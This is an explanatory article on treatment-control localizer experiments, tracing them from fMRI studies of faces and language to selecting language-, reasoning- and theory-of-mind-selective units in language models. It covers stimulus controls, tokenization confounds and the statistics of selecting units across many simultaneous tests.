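# Treatment-control experiments on artificial neural networks: varying the input and measuring the change in activation

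## What a treatment-control experiment is, and how it passed from brains to artificial networks

A treatment-control experiment on an artificial neural network compares the network's internal activity on two sets of inputs. Every input in the treatment set has the property the researcher wants to study, such as being a grammatical sentence or a picture with a face in it. The inputs in the control set lack that property but otherwise resemble the treatment inputs as closely as the researcher can manage. The difference between the network's responses to the two sets is called the contrast. If part of the network responds more strongly to the treatment set, and the sets differ only in the chosen property, then the property caused the extra response.

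Neuroscientists developed the treatment-control design to study the brain, which does many things at once. A person looking at a face also registers light and colour, keeps their eyes still and may be thinking about something else, and a recording of brain activity mixes all of this. Subtracting a recording made in a well-chosen control condition removes the activity that the two conditions share.

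### Faces and sentences in the scanner

In *The fusiform face area*, Kanwisher, McDermott and Chun (1997) showed volunteers faces and assorted common objects. They used functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which measures neural activity indirectly through changes in blood oxygen. In 12 of 15 people, a patch of the fusiform gyrus, a fold on the underside of the brain, was significantly more active for the faces than for the objects.

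That result alone has several possible explanations. Faces may hold people's attention better than objects do. Faces also belong to living things, while most household objects don't, and telling one face from another takes finer discrimination than telling a cup from a shoe. So Kanwisher and colleagues used the first contrast only to find the patch in each person, and then ran further contrasts inside it. The patch responded more to intact faces than to scrambled ones, and more to faces than to houses. In a different group of five people, it responded more to faces with the hair concealed than to hands, which are also human and alive. The response was still stronger to faces than to hands when people had to match successive pictures, a task that demands attention to both. Because the patch was fixed in advance, each new test concerned one region, which avoided the statistical problem of testing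 every point in the brain.

Neuroscientists use the term "localizer" for a standard contrast of this sort that picks out the regions responding to a given function. Twenty years later, in *The Quest for the FFA and Where It Led*, Kanwisher (2017) judged that the earlier paper's influence came less from its findings about faces than from the method it promoted.

A localizer for language took longer to develop. Fedorenko, Hsieh and colleagues (2010), in *New Method for fMRI Investigations of Language*, wanted one that would work in a single person in a short scan. Earlier studies had often compared a language task with staring at a cross on the screen. That comparison shows strong activity, but plausibly in many regions that have nothing special to do with language. Fedorenko and colleagues chose a narrower contrast, with sentences such as "THE DOG CHASED THE CAT ALL DAY LONG" as the treatment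 and lists made mostly of pronounceable non-words, such as "BOKER DESH HE THE DRILES LER CICE FRISTY'S", as the control. Readers see letter strings and work out how they sound in both conditions, but they retrieve a full set of word meanings and combine them only when reading sentences.

The study ran three experiments with a total of 37 participants, and the last two addressed doubts about the first. In the first, participants read silently in 24-second blocks of five items. Sentences are more interesting than non-words, so the extra activity might have reflected alertness. The second experiment added a memory test after each item. Non-words are harder to remember, so effort should now raise activity more in the control condition. The third presented the material both in print and aloud, because a region that handles meaning should respond either way. Thirteen regions passed, three of them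 with a borderline result on one of the four criteria. To avoid circularity, the researchers measured each region's response on scans they had not used to define it.

They also found that brains differ a great deal in detail. Even at the points where people overlapped most, only 18 of 25 showed a significant response. Within the 13 regions, the pattern of activity correlated at 0.52 on average between two halves of one person's data, and at 0.10 between different people. This variation is the argument for running a localizer on every individual. Researchers still use the sentence contrast, and Tuckute, Lee and colleagues (2026) sped it up to 200 milliseconds per word in *A 3.5-minute-long reading-based fMRI localizer for the language network*.

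### What there is to record in a network

An artificial neural network turns an input into a list of numbers and passes the list through a series of layers. A typical layer multiplies the numbers it receives by weights set during training, adds up the results and applies a simple function, such as replacing negative values with zero. Each number in the layer's output is a unit. The value a unit takes for a particular input is its activation, which varies with the input while the weights stay the same.

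Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and represents each token as a vector, a list of perhaps several thousand numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of blocks. Within a block, an attention step brings information from other tokens into each token's vector, and a feed-forward step then processes each vector separately. The block adds the results of both steps to the vector. The resulting vector is the block's output, and it is a convenient place to record because it is all that the next block receives about that token. If each number in each block's output counts as a unit, a model with 32 blocks and vectors of 4,096 numbers has 131,072 units, each with one activation per token. Researchers can also record inside a block, from the neurons of the feed-forward step or from the attention heads, which are the separate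 components of the attention step.

Write $a_u(x)$ for the activation of unit $u$ on input $x$, after settling on one token or an average over tokens. With a treatment set $T$ and a control set $C$, the simplest contrast for that unit is the difference between two means:

$$\Delta_u = \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{x \in T} a_u(x) \;-\; \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{x \in C} a_u(x)$$

A unit whose activation averages 2.1 on sentences and 0.4 on lists of non-words has a contrast of 1.7. How much the unit's activation varies from one sentence to the next determines whether that difference is large. A unit's selectivity is how much more strongly it responds to one kind of input than to others.

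### Changing the input and changing the network

A researcher can also alter an activation directly. Ablation, for example, removes a unit's contribution by setting its activation to zero or to its average. Researchers use "treatment" for both this and a change to the input, because in causal inference a treatment is whatever the experimenter sets. The two are easier to tell apart if "treatment" refers only to changes to the input and "intervention" to changes to the internal activations.

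A treatment shows what a unit responds to, whereas an intervention shows what depends on the unit. *Multilevel Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks* (He, Achterberg and colleagues, 2024) warns that localizing a function by contrast yields only a correlation. The experimenter chose the inputs, so a well-controlled difference in input does cause the difference in activation. But the warning is right about the step from "this region is active during the task" to "the task needs this region". For example, the paper notes that parts of the prefrontal cortex are more active when people deceive, but researchers still dispute whether those parts contribute to the deceiving.

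### From single cells to language models

Before localizers, which start with a function and look for the parts that respond to it, an older line of work started with one cell and looked for the stimulus that would excite it. In the 1950s David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel projected light and dark spots while recording from single neurons in the visual cortex of cats, but the neurons did not fire. *The life of the cortical column*, a history of this research, reports that in 1958, after several hours of recording from one cell, the cell suddenly fired "like a machine gun" as the two slid a black dot into the projecting instrument. The cell had responded to the edge of the glass slide, which cast a faint moving line on the retina, and not to the dot.

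Hubel and Wiesel could then compare cells' responses to bars projected at different angles. They found that most cells in the primary visual cortex respond best to a particular orientation, as the review *Beyond Rehabilitation of Acuity, Ocular Alignment, and Binocularity in Infantile Strabismus* describes. Their 1962 paper, *Receptive Fields, Binocular Interaction and Functional Architecture in the Cat's Visual Cortex*, describes how complex the cells' response patterns were.

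Researchers who looked inside image-recognition networks found units that behaved much like these cells. The interpretability researcher Chris Olah and his colleagues list neurons selective for curves at particular orientations, for boundaries between fine and coarse texture, and for whole objects such as aeroplanes. In *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021), Olah mentions a unit in the vision network InceptionV1 that his colleagues all know by its index, 4c:447, as a car detector. Researchers studying networks can also use feature visualization instead of relying on a lucky accident like the one with the slide. They start from random noise and repeatedly adjust the image to raise one unit's activation. If a whole dog's head appears, the unit responds to dogs' heads, but if only an eye appears, it probably responds to eyes. Olah cautions that the result depends partly on the constraints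 the researcher puts on the image.

Work on language models also began with single units and later moved to localizers. By 2017 researchers had reported a neuron that tracked the sentiment of a text, and others later found neurons selective for syntax and attention heads selective for grammatical relations. In August 2024, He and colleagues still described functional localization in artificial networks as in its infancy. Later that year, researchers ran the contrast between sentences and non-words on language models.

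### The case for borrowing, and a warning that comes with it

He and colleagues argue that neuroscience and interpretability research face the same problem, which is to explain how the behaviour of a whole system arises from a very large number of simple parts. Neuroscience has worked on it for longer and has made more mistakes. They organize its methods using the vision scientist David Marr's three levels of explanation. A cash register, for example, adds numbers (the computational level) by summing digits from the right and carrying (the algorithmic level), using gears or circuits (the implementation level). Localizers, measurements of selectivity and interventions all belong to the implementation level, where He and colleagues think interpretability research has concentrated.

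Part of their case is that the two fields keep arriving at the same ideas under different names. For example, neuroscientists say "mixed selectivity" and interpretability researchers say "polysemanticity" when one unit responds to several unrelated things. Their main advice is to study behaviour closely before looking for the mechanism behind it. They ask whether anyone has characterized planning or deception in language models well enough to know what to look for when searching for the responsible units. Treatment-control experiments require the same understanding, because a researcher must know what deception consists of to build a control condition that lacks only deception.

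Vilas, Adolfi and colleagues (2024), in *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience*, also start from Marr but are more critical of current practice. They say many interpretability studies stop after finding a component that affects a behaviour, as though that explained it. In their view, an explanation would have to state what the component does and how it works with the others, step by step. Their precedent comes from neuroscience, where researchers had long known which brain circuits take part in processing speech but understood them much better only after someone proposed the computational steps involved.

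Vilas and colleagues also give an example from language models. Researchers had located layers of a GPT model that carry factual information, but intervening on those layers turned out not to edit the facts reliably. Vilas and colleagues conjecture that a detailed account of how the model recalls facts might have predicted this. Regardless, the failed edits show that a researcher can know where a model carries information and still be wrong about what changing it will do.

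### What is easier in a network, and what is harder

Olah's essay mostly lists the advantages of studying artificial networks over brains. A neuroscientist records from a small sample of neurons, or uses fMRI to measure volumes a few millimetres across that each contain many neurons. In an artificial network, a researcher can record every neuron on millions of inputs, with no recording noise or fatigue. The neurons don't change between recordings, so the researcher can go back for anything the first recording missed, and colleagues elsewhere can study identical copies. Researchers can also ablate neurons without surgery.

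Fedorenko and colleagues gave each participant between 24 and 32 blocks per condition, and averaging over that many blocks reduces noise from the scanner and the participant. A network returns the same activations for the same input, apart from small rounding differences between machines, so presenting a sentence twice adds no information. All the variation comes from the inputs, so only new inputs can reduce the statistical uncertainty. Fedorenko and colleagues also had to balance the order of conditions within each scan. A network that receives each input separately has no order effects, because it carries nothing over from the previous input.

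Even with full access to a network, researchers still have to work out which conditions to compare. Olah concedes that nobody has a list of the functions a neuron might perform, so it is hard to name a few hypotheses and design an experiment to distinguish them. He and his colleagues point to the worm *C. elegans*. Biologists have mapped all its neurons and their connections, but could not explain its behavior from the map alone.

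Anatomy also makes selective regions easier to find in brains than in networks. *An efficient multifunction fMRI localizer for high-level visual, auditory, and cognitive regions* notes that the selective regions of the human cortex lie in approximately the same place in virtually every neurotypical person, even if the exact location varies. Researchers therefore know roughly where to look for the face area, and Fedorenko and colleagues used the overlap between people to decide which patch in one brain corresponds to which patch in another. The units within a layer of an ordinary network have no fixed arrangement. Swapping two neurons along with their incoming and outgoing weights doesn't change the function the network computes. If the same design is trained again from a different random start, a car detector, if one forms at all, can turn up at any index in the layer. Depth gives some guidance,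 since early layers of vision networks tend to respond to edges and textures and later ones to more complex patterns. A few research groups have given networks an artificial spatial layout, but in other networks the search has to cover every unit, which brings back the problem of many simultaneous tests that Kanwisher and colleagues had avoided.

The researcher must also decide what to count as a unit. It could be a single neuron, an attention head, a whole layer, or a direction in the space of activations (a weighted combination of many neurons). Vilas and colleagues complain that studies usually choose by habit. Many researchers assumed that meaningful features would line up with single neurons, but later work suggested that networks may represent more features than they have units, so that features share units. This is called superposition. If it occurs, a contrast on single neurons could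 show a weak response spread over hundreds of them, while a contrast along the right direction would show a strong one.

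## Choosing the inputs and the control condition

A contrast measures the combined effect of every difference between the treatment and control inputs, including differences the researcher never noticed, so the control is as important as the treatment. In the table below, the treatment is always an ordinary English sentence, and only the control changes.

| Control | Example | What still differs from a sentence |
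|---|---|---|
| Random characters | XQ VKFZ PLWJ | spelling, word meanings, grammar |
| Non-words | WAS DURING CUSARIST FICK PRELL | word meanings, grammar |
| Nonsense sentence ("Jabberwocky") | AFTER THE BONTER MELIVERED THE PERLEN | word meanings |
| Scrambled words | IN BECAUSE NEW ROBBERY SOON EVERY | grammar, meaning of the whole |
| Ungrammatical sentence | The actresses stands | one rule of grammar |

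*The LLM Language Network* (AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues, 2025) ran the language localizer on language models and recorded responses to the first four controls. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues, 2026) used the fifth. A unit that responds to familiar nouns would show a large contrast against random characters or non-words, but little or none against scrambled words. A unit that responds only to subject-verb agreement might be easy to miss with the first four controls but stand out with the fifth. Calling a unit "language-selective" therefore tells the reader little unless the researcher also names the control.

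All five controls are also harder to predict than an ordinary sentence, which matters because a language model learns to predict the next token. A unit whose activation simply rises when text is predictable could therefore respond more strongly to ordinary sentences than to any of the controls. One way to test for this is to add sentences that are grammatical but odd, chosen so that the model gives them about the same low probability as the controls. If the unit still responds more strongly to the odd sentences than to the controls, predictability doesn't explain the difference.

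### What each kind of control removes

The crudest control is a low-level baseline, such as random characters for a language model or a cross on a screen for a person. Subtracting the baseline activation removes only what the network does with any input, so the difference still includes nearly everything else it does with the treatment input. This control is mostly useful for checking that the recording works.

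A matched stimulus resembles the treatment in respects that the researcher has listed in advance. For example, a list of 12 non-words matches a 12-word sentence in length and roughly in spelling. Any difference that the researcher did not think to list may remain. Each matched control addresses a particular alternative explanation, and it helps to write that explanation down. *Heterogeneous Neural Predictivity from Language Models During Naturalistic Comprehension* (2026), a study that uses language models to predict brain activity, does this for each of its controls. Shuffling the tokens tests whether the same words would give the same result in a different order.

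A minimal pair controls for much more, because its two inputs share nearly all their words. Kryvosheieva and colleagues took their pairs from BLiMP, which has 1,000 sentence pairs for each of 67 grammatical phenomena. One sentence in each pair breaks a rule. In another common form, both inputs are correct but need different continuations. For example, "The keys on the cabinet" needs "are", while "The key on the cabinet" needs "is" (Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle, 2025, *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*).

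The difference in activation between treatment and control includes any response to the specific word that was changed. A unit that responds only to the word "keys" will show a difference, just as a unit that responds to plural subjects in general will, so the researcher needs many different nouns. Breaking a grammatical rule in more than one way also helps. For the agreement between words like "these" and the nouns that follow, BLiMP has one set of pairs that changes the noun and another that changes the word before it.

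Minimal pairs can also cancel out activation that is relevant to the task. In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) built pairs for 46 tasks, one of which is 132 − 129 and 130 − 129. Both inputs are subtractions, so a unit that takes part equally in every subtraction has a contrast of zero. The pair can only reveal units whose activation depends on the particular numbers. Some of the other pairs differ in more than the answer. In the floating and sinking task, one scenario has a hollow rubber duck in a bath and its partner has a heavy iron chain in a swimming pool, so "hollow" and "heavy" vary along with the answer.

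A sham contrast compares two sets of inputs that don't differ in the property being studied, to show what the procedure returns when there is no such difference. Kryvosheieva and colleagues took only the grammatical sentences for each phenomenon, randomly relabelled half of them "ungrammatical", and selected the most responsive units in two separate halves of the data. The two selections overlapped about as much as would be expected by chance. This makes it unlikely that the real contrasts merely found units with unusually large or variable activations.

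A sham contrast, made by shuffling the labels, can't detect a confound that is correlated with the real labels. Suppose the ungrammatical sentences also contained rarer words. Shuffling would break the labels' link with rarity as well as with grammar, so the sham contrast would show no effect. The researcher can only deal with this confound by matching the inputs better.

### Confounds in text

Tokenization introduces several confounds. A tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, usually keeps common words whole and breaks unfamiliar strings into pieces, so twelve non-words tend to make more tokens than twelve words. *LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (2026) examined text that models wrote under invented rules and found fewer characters per token where the rules required text less like English. AlKhamissi and colleagues evened out the length by cutting every input to at most 12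 tokens, but 12 tokens may hold most of a sentence and only a few non-words. They also recorded at the last token, which in the control condition will often be a fragment of a non-word.

Researchers can match inputs more strictly when they can choose the words. Han and colleagues discarded every pair whose members differed in token count. *Do Syntax Heads Influence Model Behavior?* (2026) replaced some nouns with single-token ones, changing "pumpkin" to "stone" and "gnome" to "bear". *Instruction Capacity* (2026) assembled 2,220 words that are each one token in three different tokenizers, so swapping one word for another never changes the length of a prompt, though a model with a fourth tokenizer needs a new list.

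Inputs with the same number of tokens can still differ in how familiar those tokens are. The fragments of a non-word seldom occur together in ordinary text, and a unit may respond to this rarity rather than to the missing meaning. Scrambled sentences avoid part of the problem because they can use the same words as the treatment. If the two conditions need different words, the researcher can match them for frequency. *When More Becomes Less* (2026) began with 261 nouns and balanced them between common and less common, and between concrete and abstract, across 12 classes of meaning. It then kept only the single-token words, which left 182 to 258, depending on the model family. This filter probably removes more of the rarer words, so the balance is worth rechecking.

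Researchers often generate their items from templates, and a template can reveal the answer. *Logical subspace in LLMs* (2026) describes true-or-false questions that were supposed to require a chain of deductions. In an early version, every false question asked about a category that the premises never mentioned. A rule that answered "true" whenever the premises mentioned the category got all 800 questions right without any deduction. Researchers can catch this problem by writing down the simplest rules that might work and scoring them before recording activations. It also helps to test the chosen units on materials that someone else built differently, as Kryvosheieva and colleagues did with sentences from three other sources.

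Most tasks also need some instructions around the item. Han and colleagues, for example, used phrases such as "Reply with only the chosen statement, no other words." If both conditions have the same instructions, the instructions cancel out when the researcher records at a single token. If the researcher instead averages over all the tokens, longer items in one condition give the instructions less weight in the average, and a unit can show a contrast for that reason alone. Averaging over only the item's tokens avoids this. When two tasks have different instructions, the researcher can reword or swap the instructions and see whether the same units respond.

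Topic vocabulary is harder to remove, because questions about people mention people and questions about objects mention materials. Han and colleagues grouped their tasks by which units they shared, and the groups largely matched four kinds of ability: language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning. To check whether subject matter could explain this, they also grouped the tasks by the prompts' shared vocabulary and by a neural network's measure of similarity in sentence meaning. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match with the four kinds, grouping by units scored 0.78, by vocabulary 0.12 and by meaning 0.39. Subject matter therefore seems to explain only part of the pattern.

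They also put the same inputs through GPT-2, an old model that represents the meanings of the words but fails most of the reasoning tasks. GPT-2 separated language from the rest but did not separate the three kinds of reasoning. Running the experiment on a model that can't do the task is useful because any pattern that still appears may come from the inputs. But this comparison is loose, because GPT-2 is nearly 200 times smaller than the smallest of the main models and so differs from them in much more than whether it can do the tasks.

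Finally, one condition may be harder than the other, and units may then respond to the model's failure rather than to the property under study. Han and colleagues kept only pairs in which the model got both versions right, and average accuracy on the four kinds of task ran from 81% to 85%. Researchers have to measure difficulty on the model itself, because difficulty for humans is a poor guide to difficulty for the model. In *Logical subspace in LLMs*, both models got everything right on an easy memory task with a list of 8 words and on a hard one with 48. *Do Syntax Heads Influence Model Behavior?* also checked its items on the model and dropped two sentences for which the model's probabilities didn't show the intended difference.

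### Two stimulus sets borrowed from neuroscience

A control designed for people cancels out processes that people have. Non-words, for instance, cancel out the work of seeing letters and sounding them out, which a text model doesn't do. They also differ from real words in how they are split into tokens, which doesn't affect human readers. He et al. warn that assuming a model works the way humans do can hinder the search for its mechanism, and that results from one model may not hold for another.

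Neuroscientists find the brain regions that people use to think about other minds by comparing brain activity during ten false-belief stories and ten false-photograph stories. In one false-belief story, a family leaves a tied game because they expect the rain to postpone it, and the game then ends 5–3 while they are on the subway. In the false-photograph stories, a photograph, map or written record is out of date. Both kinds require the reader to keep track of an outdated version of events, but only the false-belief stories present that version as someone's belief.

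AlKhamissi and colleagues gave language models the same stories, including the instruction to press button 1 for "true". That instruction is harmless because it appears in both conditions. Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025) point out in *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks* that the false-photograph stories contain no human agents, which is a more serious problem. A unit that responds to names or families could be selected even if it has nothing to do with beliefs. The human experiment has the same problem, but it matters more when the search covers every unit in a network, because some units will probably respond to incidental wording in just twenty stories.

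Stories about true beliefs would make a closer control. They would have the same characters and objects, but the character would be present when the object moves and know where it is. This contrast is narrower because both conditions involve somebody's beliefs, and only one involves a mistaken belief. Jamaa and colleagues suggest adding a second contrast from neuroscience, which compares 48 stories about people in physical or emotional pain with versions of the same stories without the pain. The researcher would then keep only the units that respond in both contrasts.

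The arithmetic set comes from research on the multiple-demand network, a group of brain regions that become more active as almost any task gets harder. In the human version, hard problems have sums above 20 (such as 18 + 5) and easy ones have sums below 10 (such as 4 + 2). AlKhamissi and colleagues used larger numbers for the models, adding numbers from 100 to 200 in the hard problems and from 1 to 20 in the easy ones. One of their easy problems, 7 + 15, would have counted as hard in the human version.

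It's not clear that this contrast measures effort in a network. A transformer puts every token through the same layers however hard the problem is, whereas a person can spend longer on a harder sum. The prompts also include the answer after the question, so the model doesn't have to calculate it. The size of the numbers certainly differs between the two conditions, so units that respond to three-digit numbers would pass the test.

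The numbers also differ in experiments on people, but neuroscientists have found the same regions with spatial and verbal tasks, where digits can't explain the result. Jamaa and colleagues recommend testing models on a wider range of tasks too, adding multiplication, division, logic puzzles and memory tasks. Experimenters could also keep the number of digits the same and vary only whether the sum requires carrying, as in 151 + 192 against 151 + 132, after checking that the model does worse on sums with carrying. Both borrowed sets have so far given inconsistent results in language models, and weak controls may be part of the reason.

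### Inputs on which rival explanations disagree

When a researcher is testing two specific explanations, it can be quicker to find inputs for which they predict different results than to match the treatment and control inputs in every other respect. For example, images described by He and colleagues combine the shape of a cat with the texture of an elephant's skin. An ordinary photograph of a cat can't show whether a network recognizes it by shape or by texture, because both indicate a cat. The mixed images showed that convolutional networks, a common type of vision network, relied more on texture.

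Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2019), in *Controversial stimuli*, turned this idea into a search procedure for comparing whole networks as models of human vision. Networks that read handwritten digits almost perfectly will agree on nearly every ordinary digit, even if they are right for different reasons. Golan and colleagues give the example of a network that tells pets from wild animals by traces of the camera, because owners photograph their pets with phones and professionals photograph wild animals with better equipment. To separate such networks, the procedure looks for an image $x$ that network $A$ classifies as $y_a$ and network $B$ as $y_b$. In its simplest form, the score to maximize is

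$$c(x) = \min\{\,p_A(y_a \mid x),\; p_B(y_b \mid x)\,\}$$

where $p_A(y_a \mid x)$ is the probability that $A$ gives to $y_a$. The score is high only if both probabilities are high. The search starts from random noise and adjusts the image step by step until, say, $A$ sees a 7 and $B$ sees a 3. Because their networks could report several digits in one image, Golan and colleagues used a longer version that also requires $A$ not to see the 3 and $B$ not to see the 7. Some searches fail. But if one succeeds, at least one of the networks must disagree with whatever people see in the image.

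Thirty people judged 720 of these images, made from every pairing of nine networks, along with 100 ordinary digits. The network that best predicted their judgments had learned what images of each digit look like, rather than only how to tell the digits apart. No network fully explained the judgments. Many images from pairs of conventional networks were unrecognizable to people, which was evidence against both networks.

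*Distinguishing representational geometries with controversial stimuli* (2022) applied the approach to judgments of how different two faces look, comparing six networks on random faces, systematically varied faces and controversial faces. On the controversial faces, one network predicted people's judgments significantly better than the other five, and a second set of controversial faces gave the same result.

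The same reasoning can be used to compare two descriptions of a single unit. Suppose a unit in a vision network responds to photographs of cars. It might be a car detector, or it might respond to any row of windows above wheels. Most photographs of cars fit both descriptions, but a bus fits only the second and a car with its wheels off fits only the first, so these inputs can help distinguish the two. Inputs chosen this way are deliberately unrepresentative. The face study therefore uses accuracy on its controversial set to compare networks, not as an absolute measure of how good they are. To learn how a unit behaves in normal use, a researcher still has to record it on ordinary inputs.

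## Measuring the change in activation and deciding which units responded

The researcher runs each input through the network and records the activations. For the language localizer, AlKhamissi and colleagues ran 240 sentences and 240 lists of non-words. In a model with 131,072 units, a single 12-token input yields about 1.6 million activations. The researcher then has to reduce these to one number per unit, compare the two conditions and decide which differences count. Different choices at these steps can produce quite different lists of units from the same recordings.

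### From many activations to one number per unit

Most studies either keep the activation at the last token or average over all the tokens. AlKhamissi and colleagues used the last token for language and the average for arithmetic and for theory of mind, which is reasoning about what other people believe or want. In these models a token receives information only from earlier tokens, so only the last token's activation can reflect the whole input. But that activation also depends on what the last word is. AlKhamissi and colleagues' theory-of-mind prompts end with the answer, "True" or "False", so an activation recorded there would depend partly on which answer was given. *On Emergent Social World Models* (Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues, 2026), a later study of theory of mind, avoided this by recording at the last token before the model has to answer.

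An average covers the whole text but dilutes a brief response. If a unit's activation rises by 6 at one token out of 12, its average rises by only 0.5, and a unit that rises by 1 at every token would rank above it. Text length can also affect the average, because some units in language models take a huge value at the first token of any text. A first-token value of 600 adds 60 to an average over 10 tokens but only 50 to an average over 12, so the unit's average changes by 10 between conditions that differ only in length.

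Unlike a neuron's firing rate, a unit's value in a block's output can be negative, so the researcher must also choose whether to keep the sign. Suppose a unit sits at −2 on sentences and −1 on non-words. Its signed contrast is −1, so a search for the largest positive differences misses it. If the researcher compares magnitudes instead, the contrast is +1 and the unit may be selected. Magnitudes can also hide a response. A unit at 1 on every sentence and −1 on every list of non-words separates the conditions perfectly, yet its magnitude is the same in both. Kryvosheieva and colleagues compared magnitudes, while Jamaa and colleagues kept the sign. When a study uses both magnitudes and averages, it matters which is taken first, because a unit that alternates between 3 and −3 from token to token has an average of zero but an average magnitude of 3.

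A few studies also blend each unit's activation with those of its neighbours. This only makes sense in a topographic model, whose units have positions on an artificial sheet. In *TopoLM*, Rathi, Mehrer and colleagues (2024) trained a small language model to predict text while also rewarding similar responses in nearby units. They then smoothed the activations across the sheet before comparing conditions, to imitate the coarse resolution of fMRI. After smoothing, a unit can pass the test because its neighbours respond. In *Discovering Functionally Selective Brain Regions with a Deep Topographic Multimodal Model*, AlKhamissi, Mehrer and colleagues (2026) compared Topo-Omni, a larger topographic model that takes in video, sound and text, with a version trained without the spatial reward. They found small clusters of voice-selective units in the comparison model too, and attributed them mainly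 to the smoothing.

### Comparing the two conditions

Each unit now has 480 numbers, one per input. The difference between the two means takes no account of how much the unit varies from one sentence to the next. Most localizer studies therefore use Welch's t, which divides the difference by its own uncertainty:

$$t = \frac{m_1 - m_2}{\sqrt{\dfrac{s_1^2}{n_1} + \dfrac{s_2^2}{n_2}}}$$

Here $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the unit's mean activations in the treatment and control conditions, $s_1$ and $s_2$ are the standard deviations, and $n_1$ and $n_2$ are the numbers of inputs. Welch's t-test, unlike the older t-test, allows the two conditions to have different spreads.

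Take a unit with a mean of 0.9 on the treatment inputs and 0.6 on the controls, and standard deviations of 0.8 and 0.7. With 240 inputs per condition,

$$t = \frac{0.9 - 0.6}{\sqrt{\dfrac{0.64}{240} + \dfrac{0.49}{240}}} \approx \frac{0.3}{0.069} \approx 4.4$$

With 10 inputs per condition, the denominator grows to about 0.34 and t falls to about 0.9. The p-value rises from about 0.000015 to about 0.38. A p-value is the probability of getting a t at least this far from zero if the unit, in general, responded equally to both kinds of input. So the same means and standard deviations are strong evidence of a difference in the larger experiment but almost none in the smaller one.

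The researcher calculates a p-value to learn about sentences in general, of which the 240 are a sample. The network gives the same output every time it receives the same input, so there is nothing to test about these 480 inputs alone, where the unit responds more strongly to the treatment inputs by exactly 0.3. The standard deviations measure how much the unit varies across the sample, and the test concerns what would happen with new inputs drawn in the same way.

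Neuroscientists have often neglected this. Westfall, Nichols and Yarkoni (2017), in *Fixing the stimulus-as-fixed-effect fallacy in task fMRI*, point out that the standard fMRI analyses don't model the variation between stimuli in a way that supports conclusions about new ones. Strictly, those studies' conclusions apply only to the faces or words the participants saw. The analyses can still support conclusions about other people, because the participants are also a sample, but in an experiment on a single network the stimuli are the only sample.

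The inputs also have to be independent of one another. Ranka and Chopra (2026), in *Denoising Models Develop Human-Like Perceptual Illusion Representations Across Architectures*, tested image models on colour illusions. Many of the 72 pictures in the collection they used were flipped copies of others, which could have inflated the results, so they kept only the 35 originals. Sentences from a single template cause a milder version of this problem, since a thousand of them may carry only as much information as a few hundred written independently.

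If the inputs come in matched pairs, a paired test can be much more sensitive. It divides the mean within-pair difference by its uncertainty, so anything that raises or lowers both activations equally cancels. Suppose the 240 treatment inputs in the example each have a matched control, and the unit's activations on the two members correlate at 0.8. The differences then have a standard deviation of about 0.48, and t rises from 4.4 to 9.6. Tsvilodub and colleagues used a paired test for the two of their four stimulus sets in which every treatment item had its own control. Kryvosheieva and colleagues gave up this advantage by running the ordinary Welch's test on their minimal pairs.

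### Testing 131,072 units at once

By convention, a result is significant if its p-value is below 0.05. A unit that doesn't respond to the contrast therefore has a 5% chance of passing the test. If none of 131,072 units responded, about 6,554 would still pass by chance. A well-known fMRI study found apparent brain activity in a dead salmon for the same reason.

The strictest common remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests. Here the threshold becomes 0.05 / 131,072, or about 0.0000004, which keeps the chance of any false positive at or below 5%. The unit in the example would fail, because its t is 4.4 and it would need just over 5.1 with 240 inputs per condition. About 330 inputs per condition would be enough for it to pass. Bonferroni suits a researcher making a claim about one particular unit, but it discards many units with real, moderate responses.

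Controlling the false discovery rate is more lenient. It allows some false positives among the selected units but limits their expected share, usually to 5%. In the standard procedure, the researcher sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the first with 0.05 × 1 / 131,072, the second with 0.05 × 2 / 131,072, and so on. The researcher then selects every unit up to and including the last one whose p-value falls below its threshold. The cut-off is therefore less strict when many units respond. The example unit would pass if about 40 or more units had p-values at least as small as its own. Rathi and colleagues selected the language units of TopoLM this way, so the number of units depended on the data.

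Many studies rank the units by t and select the top 1% instead of using a significance threshold. In this model, that is always 1,310 units. Even if no unit responded to the contrast, the top 1,310 would have t-values above about 2.3, and each would look significant if tested alone.

| Rule | Units expected to pass if none responds | Does the example unit (t = 4.4) pass? |
|---|---|---|
| p below 0.05, uncorrected | about 6,554 | yes |
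| Bonferroni | almost always none | no |
| False discovery rate of 5% | almost always none | if about 40 or more units have p-values at least as small |
| Top 1% by t | 1,310 | if fewer than 1,310 units have a higher t |

Taking a fixed share selects the same proportion of units for every model and task, so a researcher can compare the overlap between two lists, or the damage from ablating them, without one list being much longer than the other. The share is arbitrary, however. AlKhamissi and colleagues tried several values up to 1% for language, and acknowledge that 1% may not match the real number of specialized units for reasoning or theory of mind. Kryvosheieva and colleagues repeated their main analyses with 0.5% and 5% and found the same patterns.

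Tsvilodub and colleagues required a unit to be significant after correction for multiple comparisons, and if more than 1% of units passed, they kept only the top 1%. One of their localizers required a unit to pass several contrasts at once, and often fewer than 1% of a model's units did. In those cases, a top-1% rule alone would also have selected units that failed the test.

Ranking is also unreliable with few inputs, such as the ten stories per condition that AlKhamissi and colleagues and Jamaa and colleagues used for theory of mind. Suppose the example unit's means and standard deviations are those it would have over an unlimited supply of stories. If few other units respond, it has about a 98% chance of reaching the top 1% with 240 inputs per condition, but only about a 7% chance with 10. Most of the units in the top 1% would then be ones that happened to score highly on those twenty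 stories. AlKhamissi and colleagues noticed that their theory-of-mind units were more scattered across layers than their language units, and suggest the small number of stories as a possible reason. Tsvilodub and colleagues had a language model write new items modelled on the originals, 100 for each condition, which would raise the example unit's t to about 2.8.

Researchers often use the lowest-ranked units as a comparison group. A unit's t-value is negative when it responds more to the control condition, so the units with the lowest t-values are the most selective for the control inputs. Jamaa and colleagues describe these units as the least involved in the task, but they may well be doing something relevant. Tsvilodub and colleagues instead took their comparison units from those with t-values closest to zero, which respond about equally to both conditions.

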